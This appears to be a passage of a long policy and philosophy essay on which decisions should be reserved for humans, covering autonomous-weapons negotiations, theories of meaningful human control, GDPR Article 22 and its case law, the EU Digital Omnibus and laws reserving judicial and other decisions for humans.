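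The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions. Russia objected, and by half past three the states had changed the verb to "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft something, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Most governments wanted more, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that favour a binding agreement.

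Dignity has had little influence on the wording of the experts' *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiating draft of 18 December, which doesn't contain the word. The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law. In the matched case, the drone complies as well as the pilot would, so this reason for human judgement would largely disappear. The draft comes closest to the dignity argument in a request for "due regard for ethical considerations" and in an old clause that places both soldiers and civilians under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

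Campaigners had asked for much more. Human Rights Watch (2025) told the experts that machines that target people "strip them of their dignity", and called for a ban on them. It repeated the call in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The December draft does call for states to restrict the weapons to "military objects", which might rule out aiming them at people, but its stated reason is to protect civilians.

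Later changes were mostly cuts, so dignity is unlikely to have entered the text afterwards. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean magazine report, compares the June 2026 draft with the version that states adopted in September. The states had removed a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit, and a cap on how many attacks a weapon could make by itself. They also argued over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan resisted the second phrase because it might allow control without human involvement, but the group's chair used it when he presented the adopted report, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia opposed new restrictions, partly because it said such weapons could reduce the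 harm of war, which is essentially Arkin's argument.

Less than two weeks after the conference, *Machines should not make life and death decisions (2026)*, on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, renewed the moral call for a ban on weapons that target people. But the negotiating governments have so far agreed mainly on rules about obeying existing law, and a sufficiently accurate machine could follow those rules.

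### From the battlefield to the benefits office

The argument from right reasons applies to civilian decisions with little change. If killing a man is worse when it is done for no moral reason, then taking away a woman's income is presumably also worse when it is done for no moral reason, though far less so. She has grounds for complaint even if she doesn't know that software refused her claim, and she would still have them if the agency signed the letter with an official's name.

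The comparison with artillery also applies here. The officials who approved the benefits criteria resemble the officer who releases drones over a province, because they considered only types of claim. An official who reviewed a short list of similar claims before the software settled them would be closer to the officer who limits the drones to one field and ten minutes.

A civilian agency could apply the same veto by letting its software approve claims on its own but never refuse them, just as an army could let a machine hold fire but never open fire. The humanitarian-aid system that is not allowed to reject households by itself already works this way.

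The woman's claim is stronger than the soldier's in one respect, because the law entitles her to a decision on her own condition, whereas it lets an enemy kill him for belonging to an army. Asaro's comparison with a court therefore fits her case fairly well, though it fails for most soldiers.

Other parts of the case depend on the fact that someone is killed. Heyns's remark about mortality has some force in war, where many people think soldiers may kill partly because they risk being killed themselves, but nobody expects a benefits assessor to risk his own income. Nagel's demand that we justify ourselves to an enemy is urgent because we are about to kill him. Unlike the woman, a dead soldier also can't appeal the decision.

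## When is human control over a machine meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control", which weapons negotiators keep arguing over, comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that works to limit the harm weapons do. The group wanted international law to require such control over "individual attacks". Two years later, it explained that meaningful control had to involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

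By 2014 governments were discussing the idea at the UN weapons talks, but many people had dropped the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that the control could then be over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. These demands are very different, because an army can design, test and recall a drone without anyone deciding on a particular strike. Similarly, a benefits agency could control its software closely without anyone deciding the woman's claim.

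The phrase "meaningful human control" spread beyond weapons because the problem it addresses also arises outside the military. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) explains that the phrase is supposed to pick out the kind of control that prevents responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) add in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that car accidents, medical care and the misuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. They also gave the most influential account of what the phrase means.

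### Control without a decision at the time

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first argue that control isn't meaningful just because a human is present, or "in the loop", or because a human affects the result. Someone in the loop may lack the information or options to change what matters, and someone can affect the result without understanding what the machine can do.

They turn instead to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked in 1998 what kind of control makes people responsible for their everyday actions. Their answer, guidance control, has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason to act differently would usually change what the person does. A man with agoraphobia who can't make himself go outside to help an injured neighbour doesn't meet this condition. Second, the process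 must be the person's own, which roughly means they accept that others may hold them responsible for what comes of it. Someone acting on beliefs that a brainwasher gave them fails this condition.

On this theory, responsibility doesn't depend on a special human power to escape the chain of causes, so people don't automatically lose responsibility when they delegate a decision to a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

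### Tracking and tracing

The first adapted condition is tracking. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To make this precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which requires a belief to follow the truth and not merely happen to match it. Suppose an officer uses a system to find out whether there are children at a target. It tracks their presence only if both of these are true:

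- If children were there, the system would report them.
- If no children were there, the system would not report any.

Both statements are about what would happen if things were different, so a good record doesn't prove them. For example, one image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

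The reasons a system tracks can come from designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the person operating it. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, even if its driver has an eccentric reading of them. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control, which is why she is to blame.

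The second condition is tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. Similarly, at least one person involved in designing or using a system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

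The same person has to meet both parts. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone means well. Tracing is therefore meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as to find who is to blame after one.

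### The benefits software can pass

Suppose the legislature wanted to support people whose condition stops them from working on most days. The agency's software tracks that reason if a relevant change in the woman's condition would change the result and an irrelevant change would not. The agency can test this by altering copies of old files and running the claims again. It might add ten bad days to a claimant's diary, or replace a private clinic's letterhead with a public hospital's.

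Software that agrees with the officials may still fail the test. If the two have only agreed on every file so far, the software may be relying on an irrelevant feature that happened to match their decisions, such as the length of the specialist's letter. If they would agree on any file that anyone could submit, as the matched case supposes, the software does track the officials' judgement, but that judgement may differ from what the legislature wanted.

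Tracing requires a suitable person, who could be the director of the disability programme. She has studied the tests, knows where the software is weak and can switch it off. She also accepts that people it refuses may hold her responsible. The system then meets both conditions even though nobody has opened the woman's file.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their conditions necessary, so there could be others. An obvious one to add is that a human must decide shortly before each attack, as Peter Asaro and others hold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't accept this, because they think people can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand. But they require real understanding, and doubt that official procedures alone will give commanders enough of it. A director who approved the software after watching the vendor's demonstration would not meet that requirement.

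Meaningful human control does not require a human decision in each case, which is its main difference from the dignity argument. It requires that a human be responsible for what the system does, and the director is. Susienka asks whether anyone appreciated what was at stake for this particular claimant, and nobody did. She can fairly blame the director, which gives her part of what answerability requires, but the director took responsibility only for refusals in general.

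Defenders of the dignity argument might try to build it into the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that someone has to decide which reasons are relevant. If one relevant reason is that a person should consider every refusal, the software can respond to it only by passing refusals to an official. This is coherent, but that reason would not come from the theory of control. A legislature that wants officials to decide such claims should therefore write that into the law, because requiring meaningful human control may not achieve this.

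Under a stricter definition in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), humans must make every moral decision, and machines may only carry out moral decisions that humans made in advance, without any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome. Software could then refuse a claimant who is below the qualifying age, because the legislature has already decided that case. It could not settle a conflict between two doctors' letters if weighing them is part of a moral decision. Applying this definition therefore requires deciding which of a machine's outputs count as moral decisions.

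### Robbins's ban on evaluation

In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that attempts to achieve meaningful human control have failed because nobody began by deciding which outputs are appropriate for a machine. He thinks machines should not make evaluations.

An earlier version, *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), explains the distinction with an image-recognition program. The program might label a picture "man", "black bag" and "inside", which are descriptions. It might also label the man "bad", which is purely an evaluation, or "suspicious" or "dangerous", which philosophers call thick terms because they describe and evaluate at once. Robbins would allow only the descriptions. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), he is most concerned about evaluations with morally significant consequences, such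 as detaining a suspect.

He gives four reasons for the ban:

- Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates.
- Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires.
- Machines that evaluate would be in a position to change our values.
- We judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and present AI cannot supply them.

The first reason is less damaging than it looks, because the same difficulty arises when a human makes the decision. If a program labels a defendant high-risk and a court locks him up, nobody will learn whether he would have offended, but nobody would learn that if a judge had made the same assessment either. The second reason raises again the dispute over whether a machine could be a moral agent.

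The fourth has mattered most in practice. In January 2021 the Dutch government fell over a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The following week, Delta, the Delft University of Technology's newspaper, reported Robbins's conclusion that nobody should delegate a decision to AI if the person affected could demand an explanation, as someone accused of fraud can. Better software might overcome this objection, as it might other complaints about opacity. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) ranks arguments from explanation among the strongest for human decision-makers but still finds reason to doubt them.

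Robbins's third reason is the most original. We use descriptions as grounds for evaluations, and he fears that machines will determine those grounds for us. Suppose the benefits software detects that people who post holiday photographs are less likely to be officially disabled. After several thousand refusals on that basis, claimants stop posting, doctors start asking about holidays, and "unable to work" slowly comes to imply "unable to travel" without anyone having decided that it should.

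In the matched case the software starts from the officials' standards, so this would not happen at first. But officials change their standards as they learn more, as many doctors have with chronic fatigue. Software might keep applying the old standard or drift away from it without anyone noticing. An agency could prevent much of this by having people review the criteria every year. The harm is also mostly to the public, which loses control of its own concepts, rather than to the woman in particular.

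### Suspicious people and urgent patients

Robbins suggests that a security camera should report that a man is "loitering" and "solitary", and let a human decide whether he is suspicious. This helps because a guard can check the report by looking, and the man can explain that he is waiting for his daughter. It's much harder to answer a charge of simply looking suspicious, and Robbins points out that such a label can hurt someone who is given it only because he is black.

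But "loitering" is partly an evaluation. It suggests that someone is hanging around without a good reason, which is why we don't say that commuters loiter on a railway platform. The program could report instead that the man has stood by the entrance for twenty minutes. Even then, if it alerts the guards only to people who stand alone for a long time, they will take each alert as a reason for suspicion. If the security manager decided that such people deserve attention, a human made the evaluation and the program only found the cases. But if the program learned whom to flag from old arrest records, it has in effect made the evaluation, however neutral its wording.

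Medical triage raises the same problem. Many British hospitals use an early-warning score that gives points for abnormal signs such as breathing, blood pressure and temperature, and a total of seven or more calls for an emergency response. Robbins could probably accept this score, even though it looks like a judgement about who should come first, because doctors chose the points and the cut-off and can compare them with what happens to patients. He could also accept a model that predicts the chance of a cardiac arrest within a day, since doctors can later check how accurate it was.

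A model that ranked patients by "priority", by contrast, would have to weigh a small risk of death against severe pain, and no record of later deaths could show that it had weighed them correctly. If the hospital set those weights itself, the model would again be applying a human judgement.

In an earlier paper, Robbins and Aimee van Wynsberghe distinguished being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example was Corti, software that alerts emergency call handlers when a caller may be having a heart attack but leaves the decision to them. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who want to build ethics into machines, replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They accept the distinction but recommend keeping a human in the loop in cases such as those where people disagree about the ethics. On their view, a machine might rank patients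 whenever doctors agree on the right order, which Robbins would not allow.

Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. If that is right, someone must accept responsibility for Corti's warning about a heart attack, as much as for a verdict about priority. Restricting machines to description would then not be enough for meaningful human control, and something like the tracing condition would still be necessary.

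Robbins's line works better as a limit on who chooses the standards than as a limit on the words a machine may produce. The benefits software could report that the woman's diary records eleven bad days in a month and that her specialist says she can walk 200 metres. An official would then judge whether she is unable to work. But if the legislature has fixed an exact 50-metre limit, humans have already chosen the standard, and on this reading the software could apply it and refuse her. The refusal would still be objectionable under the dignity argument, because nobody would have considered her.

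### Matching human authority to the stakes

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose three levels of human authority based on risk instead of a single standard. AI may make low-risk decisions by itself, such as those in data entry and basic customer support. In medium-risk work, such as moderating online content, it may propose a decision under human supervision. In high-risk work, such as surgery or the use of weapons, it may only assist, and a human must decide. Liu and Xu add that the human's choice must take effect, so a doctor who rejects a program's diagnosis must be able to change it.

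They don't place disability benefits on this scale. A wrongly refused claimant may lose her home. That seems closer to the risks of surgery than to the harm of a deleted post, so an official should probably decide these claims.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), on how people hand tasks to AI agents, also makes oversight depend on uncertainty. An agent should proceed smoothly when a task is not critical or the uncertainty is low, but require a justification or human intervention when uncertainty is higher or something unexpected happens. The reason is practical, since people who are asked for approval too often may start to give it without thinking. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes how programmers can do this with confidence thresholds that determine whether software acts, seeks another evaluation or refers the case to a human. It cautions that several similar machines may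 provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Sending only doubtful cases to officials helps an agency avoid mistakes, but it does not satisfy the dignity argument. A claimant whose file clearly fails the criteria would lose her income without anyone having thought about her, even though she may need the money as much as a borderline claimant does. A scheme that grades decisions by their stakes fits the argument much better, provided that it measures the stakes for the claimant, since a single refusal matters little to an agency that issues thousands.

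## What does data-protection law forbid machines to decide alone?

Protection under European data-protection law also depends on the stakes for the person affected. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The article has three broad exceptions, so it does not reserve every important decision for a human. Under one of them, the disability agency's software could refuse the woman's claim if the legislature passed a suitable statute.

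### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

In March 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed a French government plan to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. Protests led to a law in January 1978 that contained an early version of the rule against decisions made by machines alone. A court assessing someone's behaviour could not base its decision on an automated profile of that person at all. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. People could also find out and dispute the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

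The French rule covered only assessments of behaviour, so it might not have helped the woman with the spinal condition. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive was wider, covering automated evaluation of "certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. A bank could let software grant a loan without further safeguards, but if the software refused one, the bank had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by letting her put her point of view. This resembles the proposal to let an agency's software approve claims but never refuse them, though the directive was less strict about refusals.

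People hardly used Article 15. In 2001 the legal scholar Lee Bygrave compared it to a house of cards, because the right disappeared if any one of its conditions was missing. When the EU replaced the directive with the GDPR, the European Parliament tried to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text of 2016 kept only "solely". But the new article no longer required the software to evaluate someone's personal aspects, so it covers more kinds of software.

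### Was dignity the reason?

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, explained in 1990 that the first version of its rule was meant to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that powerful institutions would decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow". Shany mentions the phrase in connection with dignity, but the Commission objected that people would lose their influence over the decision.

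The Commission's second reason, given in 1992, was that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so an official might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The Commission thought software could help people decide, but "human judgement must have its place". For example, an employer should not reject a job applicant only because of a computerised psychological test.

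Meg Leta Jones, a scholar of technology law, argued in "The Right to a Human in the Loop" (2017) that the European rule exists to protect dignity, whereas American law tended to welcome automation as fair and objective. The first article of the French law gives her some support by forbidding computing to violate "human identity". But the Commission's two reasons are closer to other arguments for reserved decisions. One is taking part in the decision, which is much of what the woman wants when she asks to address the person who refused her. The other is the fear that officials will abdicate their responsibility, which resembles Susienka's concern about what officials lose. Neither reason implies that a correct decision wrongs the person it is about.

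By 2016 the official reasons had moved further from dignity. Under recital 71, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the GDPR, organisations should use sound statistical methods, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. The GDPR does mention human dignity, but in an article on employment. Most of recital 71's reasons would give the woman in the matched case no grounds to prefer an official.

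Yet Article 22 has no exception for accurate software, so an agency can't avoid the rule by proving that its system makes as few mistakes as humans, or fewer. In this respect, the rule fits the dignity argument better than its drafters' reasons do. But its exceptions don't depend on accuracy either, and they let organisations automate some decisions that, on the dignity argument, humans should make.

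### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a sufficiently serious effect. The EU's data-protection regulators explained how they understood these conditions in guidelines they revised in 2018.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status. The regulators' examples include cancelling a contract, refusing entry to a country and denying a social benefit, so the woman's case qualifies. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. Refusing someone a loan, a job or a university place would normally count. Showing someone an advertisement usually would not, but it might if a company used what it knew about the person's debts to sell them an expensive loan.

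A decision can count as "solely" automated even if a human was involved. According to the regulators, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers the relevant data. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, although it may be difficult to prove that this happened.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether the "right not to be subject" to a decision applied before someone invoked it. If it didn't, the agency could automate every refusal and wait for complaints. The regulators treated Article 22 as a prohibition, and the EU's Court of Justice has since agreed. The agency therefore needs an exception before it lets the software decide, whether or not the woman objects.

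The GDPR mostly doesn't apply to criminal justice. A separate 2016 directive lets police and criminal courts make solely automated decisions if legislation authorises them and gives people at least a right to human intervention. Neither law would therefore stop a country with such legislation from letting software sentence the burglar, though some lawmakers have reserved such decisions for humans.

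### Three exceptions

An organisation may make a significant decision by machine alone in any of three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception applies only when an automated decision is "necessary". The regulators took this to mean that an organisation can't rely on the exception if less intrusive means would achieve the same goal effectively. They accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applicants for one job might have to use software to find the plausible ones. Someone who thinks that applicants deserve a human judgement could object that the company's workload doesn't reduce what it owes each of them.

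The agency has no contract with the woman, so it would need a statute, which some countries already have. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 lets an official make benefit decisions or leave them to "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". That officer's position is much like the programme director's. Since 2017, German authorities have been able to issue social-benefit decisions entirely by machine, unless something about the case calls for an official. They must also consider relevant facts supplied by the claimant that the automated procedure would miss.

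Consent is harder for the agency to rely on. The GDPR requires people to give it freely, which a claimant can't do if refusing would mean losing her income. The agency could solve this by offering every claimant a decision by an official instead, at no disadvantage, but that would give claimants a right to choose a human decision-maker.

Article 22 also restricts decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health data. Such decisions require safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Because the woman's claim is mostly medical evidence, the agency's statute would have to meet this stricter test. A disability-benefit scheme probably serves a substantial public interest, but a lender that wanted to screen applicants by illness would find the test much harder to meet.

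An organisation that relies on contract or consent must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't list these rights for decisions authorised by law, and leaves legislators to choose "suitable measures". Recital 71 says the measures should include human intervention, but recitals aren't binding by themselves. So the express guarantee is weakest against the state, even though people usually can't take their claim elsewhere.

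Article 22 therefore mainly gives people one of the three possible rights to a human decision, the right to contest a machine's decision before a human. It bars machines from deciding alone only where no exception applies. People can't insist that a human make the first decision if automation is necessary for a contract or a statute permits it.

### SCHUFA and the hidden decision

In 2023 the Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score, it told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to say which data it used or how it weighted them, because it considered this a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that only the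 lender had made a decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view of credit scores in 2014.

The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument in case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result when it decides whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The judges also worried that if only the lender counted as making a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

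The ruling also matters for public agencies. Suppose the benefits agency buys a "capacity for work" score from a company, and officials refuse nearly everyone who scores below 40. They sign each letter and could in theory ignore the score, but under the court's reasoning the company's software may already have made the decision. The court did not say how strongly someone must rely on a score for it to count as the decision. An official who departed from the score in one case in ten might be exercising real judgement, or might only be correcting obvious mistakes.

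The court described Article 22 as protection against the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination. It did not hold that a score is wrong because no human considered the applicant's situation. If one of the article's exceptions applied, SCHUFA could continue scoring people as before.

### A right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people subject to solely automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disputed for years whether this entitled people to an explanation of their own case. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR promised only general information about how a system works, because the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears in recital 71 and not in a binding article. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps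 people use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice largely settled whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, since most people couldn't understand it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

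The explanation must describe the procedure that the organisation actually applied, so the benefits agency could not rely on a plausible account that a language model wrote afterwards. A company also cannot refuse to explain just by claiming trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right.

The explanation mostly covers what caused the decision, so the agency need not justify the 50-metre limit or give the woman anyone who can answer for it. The right also depends largely on Article 22, so the agency might owe her a less detailed account if an official had taken a real part in the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap. For most kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess people for public benefits, it provides for an explanation of the system's role even when a human made the decision.

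### Drivers dismissed by an app

Drivers have used Article 22 to challenge automated decisions by ride-hailing companies. Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its systems detected what it considered fraud, and drivers from Britain and Portugal challenged this in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber replied that specialist employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this defence in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that the employees were qualified to judge the cases or had any real influence on the result, and that the drivers had never been able to talk to them. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. In a related case in 2021, the lower court applied Article 22 to automatic deductions that another ride-hailing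 company, Ola, made from a driver's earnings.

Uber has since been fined €825 million under the GDPR for automatically deactivating drivers without human review, as *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine* (Duman, 2026) reported in August. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) also connects the fine with Article 22.

These cases show that a company can face serious consequences for breaking the rule. The Dutch appeal depended on whether anyone had really examined the accusations against the drivers, who had good reason to think that some of the accusations were false. But a driver who had committed fraud could also rely on Article 22. He would have a right to know how Uber had caught him and, unless an exception applied, to have a human decide whether to dismiss him.

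### Britain reverses the rule

Britain kept the GDPR after it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026, generally lets organisations make significant decisions by machine alone. A British lender, for example, no longer needs to show that automation is necessary for a contract or that the applicant consented to it. But organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

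The older restriction still applies to sensitive data, so a solely automated decision on a disability claim that uses medical records requires explicit consent or a sufficient legal basis. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. This definition is clearer than the EU's wording, but a minister who set a low standard for human involvement could exempt many decisions from even these safeguards.

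The reform fits the view that people mainly need protection from mistakes they can't challenge. It is much harder to reconcile with the dignity argument, since a machine may now reject a job applicant before she can ask for a human.

### The EU's proposed reform

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft in which member-state governments discussed the Commission's changes, contains the new wording. People would no longer have a "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision. Instead, such a decision would be lawful "only where" one of the three exceptions applied. An organisation could rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise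 than by solely automated means".

AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, says the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warns that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

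The first change matters less than these descriptions suggest. A rule that allows automated decisions only under certain conditions still forbids them otherwise. Courts tend to interpret exceptions to a ban narrowly, so the new wording might encourage them to read the conditions more generously, but the conditions would be the same. The change to the contract clause is more serious. At present, a lender with enough loan officers to read every application would struggle to show that it needs software to decide alone. Under the proposal, having those officers would no longer count against it. Most decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and housing lead to a contract, so the exception could cover a large share of the private decisions that Article 22 now restricts.

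At first, the governments seemed to reject the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise, from February 2026, appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed this as a sign that policymakers were listening to critics.

But a later draft, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, kept the looser contract test in recital 38 even though it restored the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. This would make the right much weaker in contract cases. Under the recital, a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive, but it needn't compare them with a human decision.

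Governments were due to approve their position at the end of June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Czech industry association AAVIT. The Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreement on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. News reports concentrated on other parts of the agreement. For example, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* highlights the decision to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, along with new rules on AI training and cookies.

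The Council can't change Article 22 without the Parliament, which had no position when Rijo (2026) described the Council's agreement in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Rudl expects the Parliament to adopt one in February 2027. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members have proposed on data protection and electronic privacy alone. The 2016 version of Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree.

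A looser contract test is unlikely to harm the woman, because her agency would rely on a statute. Another part of the package could affect her more. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse or charge for requests for access to personal data when people abused the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". That right includes the right to an explanation, which a refused claimant usually wants so that she can win her appeal. An agency might argue that winning an appeal is another purpose. The June draft is safer for her because it would require the organisation to demonstrate an "abusive intention".

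The Commission's proposal would weaken the data-protection rights of all workers in the EU, according to a European Trade Union Institute study described by Turki (2026) in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. She notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Meanwhile, regulators plan to enforce the existing rules more actively. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action.

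## Which decisions have lawmakers and courts reserved for humans?

Some laws and court policies go further than Article 22 by naming particular decisions that a human must make. None of the eight rules in this table makes an exception for software that decides better than people, but the official reasons for the rules have little to do with dignity.

| Rule | What a human must do | What machines may still do | Official reason |
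|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 61 (2024) | Make the final decision in a court case | Support judges, and do clerical work such as anonymising judgments | Risk of bias, error and opacity |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, on courts | Interpret and apply the law, assess facts and evidence, issue rulings | Help to organise courts and simplify judicial work | None in the article |
| China, Supreme People's Court opinion (2022) | Make every judicial decision | Find laws and similar cases, draft documents, flag unusual rulings | The decision-maker must be accountable |
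| Kerala High Court policy, India (2025) | Reach every finding, order and judgment | Translate, schedule and help with research, if people check the results | Judges are fully responsible for their orders |
| Germany, Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a (2017) | Make decisions that involve discretion or a margin of appreciation | Make other decisions alone, if legislation allows it | Discretion takes a human act of will |
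| EU Platform Work Directive (2024) | Restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or do anything equally harmful | Assign jobs, monitor work and calculate pay, under human oversight | Fairness, safety and accountability |
| California, SB 1120 (2024) | Deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | Help to review requests | Software may miss a patient's own circumstances |
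| US–China statement (November 2024) | Decide to use nuclear weapons | Not specified | The risks of military AI |

### Judges

The European Union's *Recital 61* (2024) holds that in court "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". But this is only a recital, and no article of the AI Act bans a machine judge. The Act classifies software that helps judges research or apply the law as high-risk, which places extra duties on those who make and use it. The European Commission's help desk for the Act gives the example of a tool that searches past cases and then suggests text for the final decision. It is high-risk because its combined outputs may materially influence the result. Like the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case, the Commission recognises that software can shape a decision that a human formally makes.

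Article 15 of the Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), a binding law, leaves every decision on the interpretation of the law, the assessment of evidence and the ruling itself to the judge. It therefore covers the small choices that an AI agent might make on the way to a ruling. A judge who let software decide which of two witnesses was telling the truth would break the rule, even if she wrote the judgment herself.

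China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, forbids AI to replace the judge in any case, "disregarding technology advancement" in the court's own English translation of its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Of the eight rules, this one most clearly reserves a decision for humans, however accurate machines become. It is guidance from the court, since China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, according to a survey by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

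The Chinese court's reason is that whoever decides must ultimately be accountable. Its president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported. Since a 2015 reform, Chinese judges have had lifelong responsibility for the quality of the cases they handle. But they answer for this largely to the court system. A defendant who wants to tell the judge that a sentence is unfair, and to hear a reply, gains little from knowing that a disciplinary committee may punish the judge ten years later.

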